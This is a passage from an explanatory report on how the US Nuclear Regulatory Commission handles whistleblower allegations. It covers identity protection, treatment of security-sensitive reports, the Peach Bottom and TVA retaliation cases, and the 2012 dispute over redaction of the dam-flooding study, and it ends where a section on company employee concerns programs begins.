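The NRC issued new guidance in December 2008, revised it in early 2010 and then wrote it into the directive. NRC (2009) set out the main changes at a public meeting on the interim version. Staff would contact allegers even if they had asked not to be contacted, to encourage them to stay involved and to get any missing details. Boards would consider combining an RFI with an inspection. In its letters to companies, the NRC would ask for the justifications that Exelon had never had to give, and staff would use a checklist to review the answers and verify parts of them independently.

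The current directive also requires managers to keep resident inspectors informed about open allegations at their plant. Visiting inspectors should hear about allegations in the areas they will inspect. Under that rule, the four inspectors who arrived on 30 April would have known what to look for.

The NRC has kept its basic policy of asking licensees about allegations but has changed the wording. Before Peach Bottom, its directive was for staff to refer "as many allegations as possible" to the licensee. The 2010 policy was to request information about "selected allegations, if appropriate." The 2024 wording, "whenever possible and appropriate", is closer to the original.

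Two other details of the 2024 text are weaker than one might expect. First, the old exclusion covered allegations against a licensee's management, while the new one covers only allegations against senior management or the people who would receive the letter, and only where an independent evaluation is unlikely. Jasinski's complaint about unnamed "Exelon management" could arguably go to Exelon again. Second, the NRC accepts asking the company follow-up questions as a way to verify its answer, which is what the inspector who telephoned Peach Bottom in 2007 did. The checklist and the questions about sampling should make a cursory review harder to defend, but a board could still choose to rely on the company.

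### How much should the company investigate?

In a 2009 letter to the NRC, POGO proposed changing "as many allegations as possible" to "as few allegations as possible." It mainly objected that a company investigating its own management failures has a conflict of interest. It also argued that people who go to the NRC usually avoid the company for a reason, such as having already tried it or being afraid of it. Unlike a company, the NRC can issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. POGO added that many guards believed the NRC was beholden to the licensees. It also said the agency could largely avoid the risk of exposing allegers to their employers by doing most of the investigating itself.

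POGO made an exception for immediate dangers, where it agreed that the company had to be involved. It also accepted that its proposal would require more NRC staff.

The NRC says it relies on licensees because they are responsible for safety and can get to the problem fastest. A regional director defended this reliance to the inspector general by pointing out that licensees had sometimes confirmed reports of inattentive guards. At the 2009 meeting, the NRC asked whether a letter to the licensee was really any more likely to expose an alleger than an inspection. The question is fair, because an inspector who asks for the records of one particular generator test also gives the licensee a clue to who raised the concern.

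The NRC's argument from responsibility shows that the company must fix a fault, but not that the company should decide whether the fault exists. Speed is a better argument, at least when a fault is urgent. At Peach Bottom, though, the region took 34 days to send its letter and had already decided that there was no immediate safety issue.

How well an RFI works depends largely on where the evidence is. If it is in a machine or a set of records, the company can produce it quickly and an NRC engineer can easily check the answer. An RFI about the technician's generator would probably work well. An RFI is much less suitable when the evidence is what employees know about each other and they are afraid of the company, because the company then has to ask them to confide in it. Jasinski had warned the NRC about exactly this problem. For such cases POGO's rule seems better, or at least an inspection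 at the same time as the RFI.

### The people who do the checking

The NRC receives about 261 allegations a year, few enough that it might seem able to do more of this work itself. It has an unusual amount of expertise. Resident inspectors work full time at one plant, including some nights and weekends, and know its equipment and people. Regional offices have specialists in subjects such as security, and headquarters has engineers who can answer a technical assistance request. The industry pays for most of this expertise, because federal law requires the NRC to recover most of its budget through fees on licensees and applicants.

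The Peach Bottom case shows that even expert reviewers need time to check a company's account and some encouragement to doubt it. The agency's resident inspectors had read Jasinski's letter, but the board did not tell them to watch the guards more closely. The security inspector who reviewed Exelon's answer had five years' experience in the region, which made him less suspicious. He knew that cases of inattentiveness had been rare at Exelon's plants and believed the company had handled them well, so he did not ask for details when Exelon said it had dealt with them properly.

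Staff time is likely to become scarcer. GAO found in September 2026 that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026. Most of the losses were voluntary retirements, so many of those leaving presumably had long experience. In 2024, Congress had given the agency new powers to hire people directly, pay them more and award bonuses. Two years later, the NRC had used only the bonuses, paying a total of $335,000 to 18 people. Officials said they first needed to work out which skills the agency was short of, using a planning tool. They had delayed the tool several times and expected to finish it by the end of 2026.

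GAO's total covers many kinds of job, so we can't tell from it how many inspectors or allegation staff have left. But Morgan Lewis expects inspection resources to decline and the remaining inspectors to concentrate on the issues most important to safety. If that happens, boards will probably send more concerns to the companies, since a letter takes the NRC much less time than an inspection.

### Investigators under the chief inspector

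The 2026 reorganization also moves OI and part of the allegation staff under the new chief reactor inspector, although the investigators still serve the other licensing offices under the NRC's April plan.

The new structure is probably in place by now. Morgan Lewis reported in May that the NRC expected to implement it by mid-summer, and in September GAO described the reorganization as "recently completed." But GAO's summary does not list the offices that moved, so the transfer of the investigators and allegation staff is a reasonable but unconfirmed inference.

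The NRC justifies the change on the grounds that about 70 percent of OI's work concerns reactors, and that moving enforcement and allegation staff closer to the inspectors and licensing engineers should help them work together. Peach Bottom offers some support for this. The region had an allegation about guards at the plant and a team of security inspectors there on the same day, but failed to connect the two. A single director in charge of inspectors, investigators and allegation staff would be well placed to prevent that.

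OI has lost some independence. It had been a separate office since 1982, and its unresolved disputes with a regional office went to an executive above both. In a reactor case, OI and the regional office now both answer to the chief inspector, who can presumably settle a dispute before it reaches that level. The chief inspector is also responsible for the inspection program's performance, and may not be eager for an investigation that suggests its inspectors missed something for years.

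A separate investigations office does not guarantee a good decision. OI was independent in 2007 and had a representative at both board meetings about Jasinski's letter, but it still declined the case. The two reviews that followed are nonetheless a reason to value outsiders. The region's own review found that staff had mishandled one of the three concerns. The inspector general, who did not answer to the region, faulted the decision to refer two of them and most of the region's handling of Exelon's answer. The inspector general remains outside the chief inspector's chain of command, but at Peach Bottom did not examine the NRC's handling of the letter until after the guards had appeared on television.

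## How are the reporter's identity and secret information protected?

Guards at Peach Bottom knew of a weakness in the nuclear plant's defences but were too frightened to write to the NRC themselves. A report like theirs contains the names of the people behind it and details that an attacker could use, both of which are worth hiding. The NRC has separate rules for protecting each, and the rules occasionally conflict.

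### Who learns the name

The resident inspector who took the technician's report of the missing generator test knows his name, and so does the allegation coordinator. Under the NRC's directive, their colleagues learn it only if they need it for their work. For example, a manager might give it to the engineer checking the generator so that the engineer can ask the technician questions. Other inspectors at the plant hear that a concern about generator tests is open, but not who raised it. The Office of Investigations (OI) always gets the name when a report involves wrongdoing or discrimination, as his does.

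According to Lochbaum's guide for campaigners, *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8* (2013), even the inspectors who look into an allegation would not normally know who made it.

The technician's file has a number, and staff can retrieve it only by that number. The NRC's 2016 manual forbids employees to keep a list matching numbers to names unless the program's adviser expressly permits it. The reason is partly legal. The Privacy Act sets conditions for any collection of federal records that an agency searches by a person's name, and an employee who kept such a list without meeting them could face civil or criminal penalties. But the rule also means that a curious official can't look up whether a particular technician has ever complained. (OI's own investigation records are different, because OI keeps them in a system that does come under the Act.)

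Much of the manual's advice is about preventing accidental disclosures. It warns staff that their email program may fill in the wrong recipient, and that an old letter reused as a template may still contain the previous alleger's details. If an alleger's name gets out, staff must report it within an hour. They should also phone the alleger to apologize, ask whoever received the name to return or delete it, and find out whether the alleger expects trouble at work.

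The NRC's practice is to neither confirm nor deny to the plant or the public that someone is an alleger. Its inspection reports describe a problem without mentioning that anyone complained about it. Staff need approval from a regional administrator or office director before telling a company that an inspection arose from an allegation. When they write to the company about a concern, they reword it to remove clues to who raised it. When someone requests documents under the Freedom of Information Act, they normally black out "fingerprinting" information, the NRC's term for details from which a reader could work out who the source was.

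The NRC can fairly easily leave out the technician's name, but the details he reported may still identify him. If only four people were in the generator room that day, a letter giving the date and the generator leaves the manager with four suspects, one of whom he has just moved to another shift. The NRC could protect the technician better by asking about all the plant's generator tests that year, but a less specific question can get a worse answer. At Peach Bottom, the NRC's letter did not mention the ready room, and Exelon's investigators never went there.

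The technician can't avoid these risks by speaking off the record, because the NRC doesn't allow it. If he asks a staff member who knows him to treat his report as anonymous, the staff member still has to put the technician's name in the file.

A caller the staff don't know has a better chance of staying anonymous, but the staff member who answers should note the phone number if it is displayed, tell the caller, and ask whether the NRC may use it if it needs more information. This could easily alarm someone who has just asked to remain anonymous, and the directive tells staff to report any sign that the practice is harming the program. The caller can phone again later to ask about progress, using an agreed code word to prove they are the same person.

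### When the NRC gives up the name

The NRC promises to make all reasonable efforts to protect an alleger's identity, and it should tell him early on what the exceptions are. It may have to disclose his name:

- to deal with an overriding safety issue;
- to obey a court or one of the NRC's own hearing bodies, or to inform Congress or another government agency;
- to support a hearing about enforcement action;
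- to pursue an investigation of wrongdoing;
- to comply with the Freedom of Information Act;
- because he has done something inconsistent with staying hidden, such as going to the media.

The list of these reasons is quite broad, although the manual's script for staff calls them "rare and exceptional". The technician's report already involves one of them, because he says someone falsified a record. OI can decide on its own to disclose his name if that would help it investigate the signature. Other staff need approval from the director of the office handling the case. In either case someone should tell him about the disclosure, but when OI makes it, the directive calls for only a reasonable effort to do so.

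The NRC can also name the reporter if he has clearly said he doesn't mind being named. It normally does so only if it needs to, and then tells the company orally so that his name does not appear in a letter.

The last exception mostly concerns people the NRC calls "widely known" allegers, such as someone who holds a press conference about a report. But if the technician sued his employer and a newspaper noticed, the NRC would usually keep protecting his identity, because it assumes few people read court files. It would stop if he or his lawyer told the press that he was the source.

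A retaliation case cannot be anonymous, because it depends on why an employer did something to a particular person. OI can't ask the plant's managers why they moved the technician off his shift without saying which technician. The NRC therefore tells him from the start that it will disclose his name if it investigates. If he expects retaliation but hasn't yet faced it, the NRC can warn the managers that it is watching, but he has to agree to be identified.

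He can change his mind if he turns down mediation or it fails, because the coordinator then asks whether he wants to take part in an investigation. He might reasonably drop the complaint about his shift and keep only his allegations about the generator and the signature, where his name is more likely to stay secret. The NRC would then probably never find out whether the plant had punished him. He could still seek a remedy from the Department of Labor, but he could hardly do that anonymously either.

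### Confidentiality agreements

Some people will not talk to the NRC under its ordinary identity protection. The NRC can offer them confidential source status, under which it promises in writing to protect their identity. It doesn't do this routinely, because it thinks the ordinary protection is enough for most allegers.

If the technician asked for a confidentiality agreement, staff would ask why he needed it, whether he had told anyone else, and whether the NRC already knew about the problem. They would also check that the subject was within the agency's jurisdiction and that he had not abused a promise of confidentiality before. A regional administrator, an office director or a senior OI agent can normally grant confidentiality. If the source can't sign an agreement at the time, an official can promise confidentiality orally, and the source usually signs within two weeks.

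The agreement brings extra precautions. To avoid exposing a source, staff may use plain envelopes with a non-government return address or drive a rental car to a meeting. Under the NRC's manual, they also can't take the source's file home or leave it in a desk overnight, though they can sometimes do so with copies of other allegation papers.

More importantly, an office director can approve disclosing an ordinary alleger's identity over his objection, but staff need a confidential source's agreement even if there is an overriding safety issue. If he refuses or staff can't reach him, the commissioners who head the NRC decide. They must also normally approve giving his name to another agency against his wishes. If an NRC hearing officer orders staff to name him, the commissioners automatically review the order and consider, among other things, whether the information is available elsewhere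 and where the source now works.

This agreement is a stronger promise, but it has gaps. If a court orders the NRC to name the source, the agency can only try to limit who sees the name. The NRC can also give the name to the Department of Justice, or to another law enforcement agency working with OI, without telling the source. It can revoke the agreement in extreme cases, for instance if the source knowingly gave false information, though it should first try to hear the source's explanation. The agreement isn't available for discrimination concerns.

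If someone refuses the agreement and still won't explain what he knows, the NRC may consider a subpoena. It can do this only if it knows how to contact him, so a very reluctant witness has a reason to withhold his contact details.

### Handling security details

The law restricts two kinds of security information that an alleger might have. Classified information is material the government keeps secret for national security, and people need a security clearance to see it. Safeguards Information is unclassified, but the law still controls who can have it. It details how nuclear facilities and material are protected, such as the layout of an alarm system or the positions of armed guards. A guard may work with this information every day, so an honest report of a problem can easily include some of it.

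NRC staff who hear from a guard, or anyone else with a security concern, should remind the person how to send sensitive information securely. The NRC's manual requires Safeguards Information to be encrypted if emailed, double-wrapped if mailed, and sent over a secure line if shared by phone or fax. If a guard starts describing a site's alarms on an ordinary phone, the staff member should arrange another way for the guard to share the details.

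Staff who suspect that a report contains Safeguards Information should confirm it before they contact the plant. This also matters to the guard, who could lose his anonymity by describing the problem in too much detail. If he has written restricted details in an ordinary email or kept them at home, somebody has to retrieve and secure them, and the manual accepts that the NRC may have to give the plant his name to do so. Staff should withhold his name if they can and tell him if they release it, but they can act without his agreement that the information is restricted and without waiting for his comments.

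The NRC's tracking database must not contain classified information or Safeguards Information. The NRC uses it to track each concern until the concern is closed, which requires only a basic description, such as "inattentive guards". Access is mostly limited to allegation staff and the inspector general's office, but other employees can get reports drawn from the database, so a secret in it might reach people who shouldn't see it. The NRC stores documents with restricted details separately, under its security rules.

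### What the closure letter leaves out

For security concerns, the NRC's directive limits what the closure letter can explain, according to how sensitive the concern is.

| Category | The concern, if true | Possible example | What the letter tells the alleger |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A weakness that many plants may share | A common type of badge reader accepts cancelled badges | His concern in his own terms, and nothing about the evaluation or conclusion |
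| II | A more serious violation or inspection finding | Guards sleep at their posts | Limited information about the evaluation and conclusion, and that the NRC is considering stronger enforcement action |
| III | A violation or finding at the lower end of the NRC's scale | A guard misses one entry in a patrol log | What the staff did and whether the concern was valid, but not how the plant is compensating for the problem |

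The manual stresses that the categories are not absolute, and the NRC's security specialists can decide to include more or less information in a particular letter. The acknowledgment letter should also warn the alleger that he may not be told much.

The NRC withholds details of security concerns from allegers because a letter confirming that certain badge readers fail would help anyone planning to break into a plant, and the NRC can't control a letter after posting it. If it withheld details only when the alleger was right, people would soon learn what the silence meant. The staff therefore assume that a concern is true when they choose its category. An alleger who was wrong about the badge readers gets the same uninformative letter as one who was right. In the manual's sample wording, the NRC tells the alleger that it is "unable to provide you with specific details".

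Secrecy prevents the alleger from checking the work. If the technician's closure letter describes tests on the wrong generator, he can write back and the review board has to meet again. Someone who reported the badge readers can also write back, but he doesn't know whether the NRC tested the right model, or tested anything. Yet he may know more about the fault than anyone at the agency, and he is the person most likely to notice a careless evaluation.

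The NRC makes an exception for concerns in the second and third categories. Staff can tell the alleger more in conversation if he asks and they can verify that he currently works in the plant's security force and normally has access to such information. This is sensible, but it excludes a guard whom the plant has fired, and someone who complains about security is rather likely to have been fired. It would also have excluded John Jasinski, who had left Wackenhut before he wrote to the NRC about Peach Bottom. He had asked the NRC not to contact him, but even if he had wanted an answer, these rules might have kept him from learning how few guards Exelon had interviewed.

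The staff record the withheld details in the allegation file, so the inspector general or another reviewer inside the government can examine them later. But that reviewer needs a reason to open the file, and normally the alleger would supply it.

### The engineers and the dams

An agency can use security markings to hide safety information that embarrasses it. In 2012, two NRC engineers, Richard Perkins and Lawrence Criscione, accused the NRC of doing this. As NRC employees, they were outside the allegation program, but unlike most allegers, they had seen the agency's analysis.

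In 2010 the NRC put Perkins in charge of a study of how upstream dam failures would affect nuclear plants. He finished it in July 2011, four months after a tsunami flooded Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant and caused several reactors to melt down. The Hill's *Nuclear engineer accuses regulators of safety cover-up* reports that the study concluded a dam failure could flood a plant badly enough to disable essential safety systems. The NRC released the study in response to a Freedom of Information Act request, with large parts blacked out.

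Perkins wrote to the NRC's inspector general on 14 September 2012 and made the letter public the same day. Truthout reported that he accused the agency of deliberately mislabelling safety information as security information to conceal it, which he called a violation of law. He said the missing passages were general descriptions. Another NRC risk engineer was most worried about the three reactors at Oconee in South Carolina, according to HuffPost's *Flood Threat To Nuclear Plants Covered Up By Regulators, NRC Whistleblower Claims*. If an upstream dam failed completely, that engineer said, what could happen there would be comparable to Fukushima.

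Four days after Perkins' letter, Criscione wrote to the NRC's chairman. According to HuffPost, he argued that if the dams really did create a security weakness, the government should be fixing it as well as keeping it quiet. An NRC record shows that by late October one of his emails to colleagues had reached the chairman's office, where a lawyer noted that senior staff were already preparing a reply to related correspondence.

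The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said publicly that the information was sensitive and that it had not made the decision alone. *Issue 204*, the public version of the study, states that the NRC coordinated with the Department of Homeland Security, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates many dams. The study found no immediate safety concern but concluded that the issue needed further evaluation. An NRC spokesman told The Hill that he could not discuss the reasons for the redactions, and that the agency had made the study part of its work on the lessons of Fukushima.

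Emails from 2011 show that NRC staff disagreed about how to mark the study. In April an NRC official told Perkins that any analysis of flooding from dam breaks would be "Official use only", a marking for unclassified documents that the agency does not want to circulate freely. The official cited Homeland Security's evaluation of critical infrastructure. In May NRC researchers drafted a memo to the agency's security office about how to handle the information. In June another NRC official wrote that the information was uncontrolled unless the office that produced it wanted the marking. He added that FERC had said by telephone that it did not object to the NRC issuing its own document without FERC's restrictive label.

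These emails make a deliberate cover-up look less certain than Perkins' letter suggests, because at least one official seems to have had a security reason in mind more than a year before the dispute became public. They also weaken the NRC's defence, because another official thought the agency was free to leave the study unmarked. PEER, an advocacy group for public employees that sued the NRC over the redactions, said that all three outside agencies had consented to the release. The June email supports this for FERC, at least at that time.

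Criscione's argument is strong but slightly too simple. A government might reasonably keep quiet about a vulnerable dam while a plant builds a higher flood wall, because the NRC doesn't control the dams and the wall takes time to build. But that reason for secrecy gets weaker the longer the work takes, and in October 2012 the Union of Concerned Scientists (2012), a group that campaigns on reactor safety, said the NRC had known about the risks for at least 15 years.

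HuffPost published details of the uncensored study on 19 October 2012. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the study showed that 34 reactors, a third of those in the country, might face floods larger than they were designed to withstand if a dam failed. The NRC later gave PEER more documents on the flood risk, including Criscione's letter to the chairman.

Criscione also took his concerns to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that receives disclosures from federal employees. The office asked the NRC to investigate. According to the office's *Despite Safety Assurances, Whistleblower Concerns About Flood Risks at Nuclear Power Plants* (2017), the NRC's internal investigation found that the NRC had acted appropriately, that Oconee's flood barrier gave adequate protection, and that all 19 plants Criscione had named were taking steps to limit the effects of floods.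 Criscione and other experts who agreed with him were not convinced. The acting special counsel encouraged the NRC to consider their comments carefully, particularly those on the height of Oconee's barrier.

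## What happens when an employer retaliates?

The technician who reported the missing generator test also told the NRC that the plant had moved him off his shift. Suppose he complained to his manager in late January and the manager moved him on 1 February. The Department of Labor can help him, but the NRC can only punish the plant or the manager. He can go to both agencies at once, and they may reach opposite conclusions, as they did in a case at the Tennessee Valley Authority.

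### Getting the job back

The Department of Labor gets its powers from section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, which protects nuclear workers and is titled *Employee protection* in the U.S. Code. The technician must file his complaint within 180 days of the shift change, so he has until the end of July. Before 1992, the limit was 30 days. The department notifies the plant, the NRC and DOE of every complaint.

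To get an investigation, the worker has to make a prima facie showing of retaliation, much like the four-part showing the NRC requires. The plant can still prevent the investigation with clear and convincing evidence that it would have moved him anyway.

The same two burdens apply when the department decides the case. The technician has to show that his complaint was a contributing factor, which is a fairly low bar. He meets it if the manager moved him partly because the other shift was short of people and partly because he had complained. The plant then has to show, again by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have moved him even if he had kept quiet. That is much harder than showing that it probably would have. On paper, the law favours the worker once he can link the complaint to the move.

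If the worker wins, the Department of Labor must order the plant to restore his old position with back pay. It can also order compensatory damages, and the plant must pay his reasonable legal costs if he asks. Either side can appeal to a federal court of appeals within 60 days, and the order stays in force during the appeal unless the court suspends it.

The statute gives the department 30 days to investigate and 90 days to issue an order. In 2005, Congress allowed workers to take a delayed complaint to a federal district court, which considers it afresh. They can do so if the department has made no final decision after a year and they have not caused the delay in bad faith. The department's OSHA regulation, *District court jurisdiction of retaliation complaints under the Energy Reorganization Act*, repeats those conditions.

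The technician also benefits from a change Congress made in 1992. The 1978 law protected workers who started, testified in or assisted with official proceedings, and it ended with a catch-all phrase about other action to carry out the law's purposes. It did not mention complaints to an employer, so someone who had told only his manager about the generator depended on a court reading that phrase broadly. The amended text, which the U.S. Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* sets beside the old one, expressly covers workers who notify their employer of an alleged violation or refuse to take part in one. Closing this gap was important because the NRC wants workers to go to their employer first.

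Congress also extended the section to many DOE contractors in 1992 (their employees have other remedies too), and to the NRC and DOE themselves in 2005.

The law does not protect a worker who deliberately causes a violation on his own initiative. If the technician was one of those who signed for the test, his protection could depend on whether a manager had told him to sign.

Another provision bars the NRC from using a worker's pending complaint at the Department of Labor as a reason to delay action on a substantial hazard. If the department finds no retaliation, the NRC may not count that as evidence that the hazard doesn't exist, since the technician could still be right about the generator even if he was wrong about why he lost his shift.

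### Punishing the employer

The NRC has its own rules against retaliation. The rule for reactors, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids much the same conduct as section 211, and similar rules cover other kinds of licensee. After the Office of Investigations (OI) looks into a case, the NRC can issue a notice of violation, propose a fine, or ban an individual from licensed work.

If the company demands a hearing, the NRC's staff must prove that the company more likely than not acted at least partly in retaliation. The company can then defend itself, but it needs clear and convincing evidence, as it would at the Department of Labor.

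A large utility has more reason to worry about a public finding by the NRC, which licenses its reactors, than about one technician's back pay, which it might regard as a minor expense. A manager who faces a ban also has a personal reason to be careful. When the Department of Labor or a court finds retaliation, the NRC can write to the company to ask what it will do about the effect on other workers. The NRC sent no such letters in 2024.

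OI has been investigating more of these cases, according to the NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*.

| Fiscal year | Discrimination investigations opened | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 11 | 16 |
| 2022 | 10 | 12 |
| 2023 | 16 | 8 |
| 2024 | 19 | 18 |
| 2025 | 23 | 25 |

Despite the increase, the number is still well below its level before the pandemic, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026).

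Fines are rare. The NRC proposed $203,400 in civil penalties for violations of every kind in 2025, none of it against reactor licensees, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). The NRC issued a notice of violation without a fine in 79 percent of the year's more serious enforcement actions. It regards this as a good sign, because it means most licensees find and correct violations themselves. That is less reassuring when the violation is retaliation than when it is a faulty valve, because a company has much less reason to look for retaliation.

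### Settling before anyone investigates

Before it investigates, the NRC offers mediation, in which a neutral mediator helps the technician and the plant look for a settlement. Mediation is voluntary, and either side can leave at any time. If it ends that way, the technician can still ask for an investigation. He can also use the plant's own dispute resolution program if it has one.

Mediation does not extend the 180-day limit for complaining to the Department of Labor. The NRC's review board might not meet until 31 March, so he might get the offer of mediation in April. If the talks lasted into August and failed, he could still have an NRC investigation but would have lost his chance of an order for back pay. He would be wise to file with the department while he negotiates.

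If the technician and the plant settle, the NRC's lawyers first check the agreement for terms that would silence him. The agency then drops the retaliation case without investigating or penalizing the plant. It does the same when the settlement comes from mediation the company arranged. FindLaw's *Employee protection* reproduces the NRC's rule for companies that transport radioactive material, which bars any settlement term that would discourage a worker from giving the NRC information. So the plant can pay the technician to drop his complaint about the shift, but not to keep quiet about the generator.

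In 2024 the NRC made 18 offers of mediation, and eight led to an agreement to mediate. By mid-April 2025 only one mediated case had ended in a settlement, and that case came from an allegation received before 2024. Two others were still open. Historically about half of mediated cases have settled, so 2024 was a poor year, although eight cases are too few to establish a trend.

The NRC argues that mediation can limit the damage to a workplace faster than an investigation can. Mediation also suits many workers. If a technician mainly wants his shift back, for example, the NRC can't order that, but the plant can agree to it in an afternoon.

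When a worker settles a retaliation complaint through mediation, the harm falls on his colleagues, who may see only that he complained, lost his shift and later stopped talking about it. The NRC never establishes whether the manager retaliated, so it has no finding to use if the same manager is accused again. A company with a weak defence also has the most to gain from settling, so mediation probably keeps some of the strongest cases out of the NRC's enforcement record.

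### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federally owned utility that runs the Browns Ferry, Sequoyah and Watts Bar nuclear plants. In March 2016 the NRC sent it a letter about a chilled work environment in the operations department at Watts Bar, where operators did not feel free to raise safety concerns. The retaliation dispute that followed two years later mostly involved licensing staff, who deal with the NRC for TVA.

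The *Memorandum and Order* (2021) of the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of administrative judges within the NRC, describes what happened. In March 2018 Erin Henderson, TVA's director of corporate nuclear licensing, complained in writing that several colleagues were trying to intimidate and undermine her. They included Beth Wetzel, who worked under her, and Michael McBrearty, who worked in licensing at Sequoyah. Henderson believed McBrearty was getting back at her for starting an investigation into his relationship with another employee. She also mentioned that Wetzel might have prompted an NRC inspection.

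A TVA lawyer investigated and concluded in May that McBrearty had harassed and retaliated against Henderson. TVA put McBrearty on paid leave, where he remained for 83 days until he resigned to take another job.

Meanwhile Wetzel had written to Henderson's supervisor, Joseph Shea, accusing Henderson of using TVA's procedures to punish people. The investigating lawyer found some of these accusations unsubstantiated and concluded that Wetzel had repeated them to the point of disrespect. Other TVA lawyers recommended dismissing her. Shea took the proposal to an internal review board responsible for making sure that TVA was not retaliating. Such boards typically include someone from the employee concerns program. The board approved the dismissal, and TVA fired Wetzel in January 2019.

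The Department of Labor ordered TVA to reinstate Wetzel and pay over $200,000, including her lost earnings and lawyers' fees, according to Insurance Journal's *Labor Dept Rules Tennessee Utility Illegally Fired Whistleblower* (2020). TVA said it had fired her for insubordination, but the department found that she had properly raised safety concerns and testified honestly about Henderson to an internal investigation. TVA disagreed with the findings. A U.S. Department of Labor news release lists $123,460 in back wages for an unnamed TVA employee, quite possibly Wetzel.

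The NRC's own case began strongly in August 2020, when the agency proposed fining TVA $606,942, banned Shea from licensed work for five years with immediate effect, and issued a notice of violation to Henderson (NRC, 2020). The proposed fine was unusually large. Utility Dive quotes Lyman, a critic of the industry, as saying that the fines the agency proposed between 2014 and 2018 totaled an average of just over $200,000 a year. In October the NRC also announced fines of $903,471 over a 2015 reactor startup at Watts Bar, but it treated that as a separate matter (NRC, 2020).

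TVA denied all four alleged violations. The NRC still imposed the $606,942 fine in its 2020 order, *In the Matter of Tennessee Valley Authority, Chattanooga, TN*, and TVA demanded a hearing.

The case against the two managers failed first. The NRC's staff believed that TVA's legal investigation and review board were cover for retaliation. A licensing board considering Shea's ban found no evidence for this, and thought the approvals from the lawyers and the review board supported his claim that he believed he was acting properly. In January 2021 the NRC's commissioners unanimously agreed that the ban should not have taken immediate effect. A week later the staff withdrew the ban and the notice to Henderson, but they still sought the full fine from TVA on the same theory.

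### What counts as retaliation

In November 2021 the licensing board threw out most of the staff's case against TVA on a point of law. It ruled that Henderson's written complaint, TVA's investigation of it, and the paid leave could not violate section 211, whatever the motive.

The reason was the wording of section 211, which forbids an employer to discriminate in an employee's "compensation, terms, conditions, or privileges of employment." The board read this as requiring a tangible change, such as a firing, a demotion or an unwanted transfer. The staff wanted to use the wider test from the Civil Rights Act's retaliation provision, under which an action is illegal if it could deter a reasonable worker from speaking up. The board observed that Congress had instead worded section 211 almost identically to the act's narrower ban on employment discrimination. Several federal appeals courts had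 already held that paid leave did not violate similar wording, at least if the employer behaved reasonably and didn't take exceptionally long to investigate.

The board also pointed out that an employer has to investigate a complaint like Henderson's to find out whether she is trying to punish a colleague for raising safety concerns. If the investigation were itself illegal, the employer would be in trouble whatever it did.

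This reading of the statute is reasonable, but it leaves a large gap. Under it, a company can investigate a worker and send her home on full pay for nearly three months, and everyone in her department will notice. The staff's test describes what frightens people much better than the board's, and Congress could adopt it by changing a few words. The board noted that the False Claims Act expressly protects workers from suspension, threats and harassment, so the drafters of a new whistleblower law, including one for AI, could use that act as a broader model. The technician would probably be protected under either test, because a move to a worse shift changes the conditions of his job.

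Wetzel's firing was clearly a tangible change, but the board left the reason for it to be decided at a hearing. The board thought the staff had so far produced "scant evidence" that TVA fired her for raising safety concerns, but there were real disputes about whether her complaints concerned safety and whether the internal review board knew she might have contacted the NRC. Henderson's original complaint had mentioned the possible contact, and Shea, who had read it, presented the case to the review board.

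The hearing never took place. Five days after the ruling, the staff withdrew the remaining charge and the entire fine in a letter, the NRC's *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action and Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalty* (2021). The letter mentioned the board's order but did not explain why the staff had dropped a charge they had not lost. Two days later, the board closed the case in its *Order (Granting Joint Motion for Termination)* (2021).

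So the NRC's judges never decided whether TVA fired Wetzel for speaking up. Labor investigators had found in her favour, but the NRC, which had the power to penalize TVA, ended up with no penalty after more than three years. TVA's safeguards against retaliation also became its managers' best defence. This may be how it should work, if the lawyers and the review board were independent and had all the facts. If they relied too heavily on Shea's account, an outsider could learn little from their approval, but the NRC would still need evidence that they had.

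### Why does the NRC confirm so few cases?

By 30 April 2025 the NRC had not substantiated any of the discrimination concerns it received in 2024. One explanation is that most of the claims are weak. Only 41 percent of those from reactor sites passed even the prima facie test. Making a claim is free, and a worker on bad terms with his manager may sincerely believe he was reprimanded for a safety concern he raised months earlier. In the TVA case, the staff still had little evidence about Wetzel's firing after the lawyers had questioned about nineteen people under oath.

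The other explanation is that retaliation is very hard to prove, even though the formal burden of proof favors the worker. The case depends on a manager's motive, and the employer has most of the evidence and employs most of the witnesses. A competent employer will also have recorded a legitimate reason before it acts. Some of what workers experience as retaliation, such as a long investigation on full pay, may not be illegal.

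The figure for 2024 does little to settle the argument, because the NRC had judged hardly any of the cases. It had closed 26 percent of those that passed the prima facie test, and in 83 percent of the closed cases the worker had withdrawn after being offered mediation or an investigation. The NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received* lists 23 such cases for that year at reactors and fuel facilities. That would mean about six closed cases, of which workers withdrew about five, leaving too few to calculate a meaningful substantiation rate.

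Those withdrawals are more informative because these workers had passed the NRC's test and could have had an investigation. Some may have found another job or settled privately with the company. Others may have been unwilling to let the NRC give their names to the managers they were accusing, which an investigation requires.

OI has probably finished investigating most of the 2024 cases, because it closed every investigation in fiscal year 2025 within 12 months. But its annual report does not give the number of discrimination cases OI substantiated, and none of the significant investigations the report describes is about retaliation.

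New qualifying cases at operating reactors fell from 21 in 2024 to eight in 2025, although there were already seven by the end of May 2026. TVA's three plants accounted for ten of the 21 in 2024, three years after the NRC abandoned its case against the company, and none in 2025. TVA's drop could be because its managers started treating people better or because its workers decided that complaining was pointless.

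The St. Lucie plant in Florida offers some support for the view that the legal test misses real problems. In 2024 the NRC received six discrimination concerns from the plant and closed them all without substantiating any. The plant does not appear in the NRC's table of cases that passed the prima facie test. That same year, after interviewing about 75 people in the operations department, an NRC team found that senior managers' behaviour had made most operators unwilling to raise safety concerns through their chain of command.

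## How do company employee concerns programs work, and how does the NRC notice when they fail?

The technician who reported the missing generator test to the NRC could have gone first to the employee concerns program (ECP) at his plant. The NRC would probably have preferred that. An ECP is often a small office, with a manager and perhaps an investigator or two. Companies design their own, so the details vary, but most work roughly the same way.

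### From the first conversation to the answer

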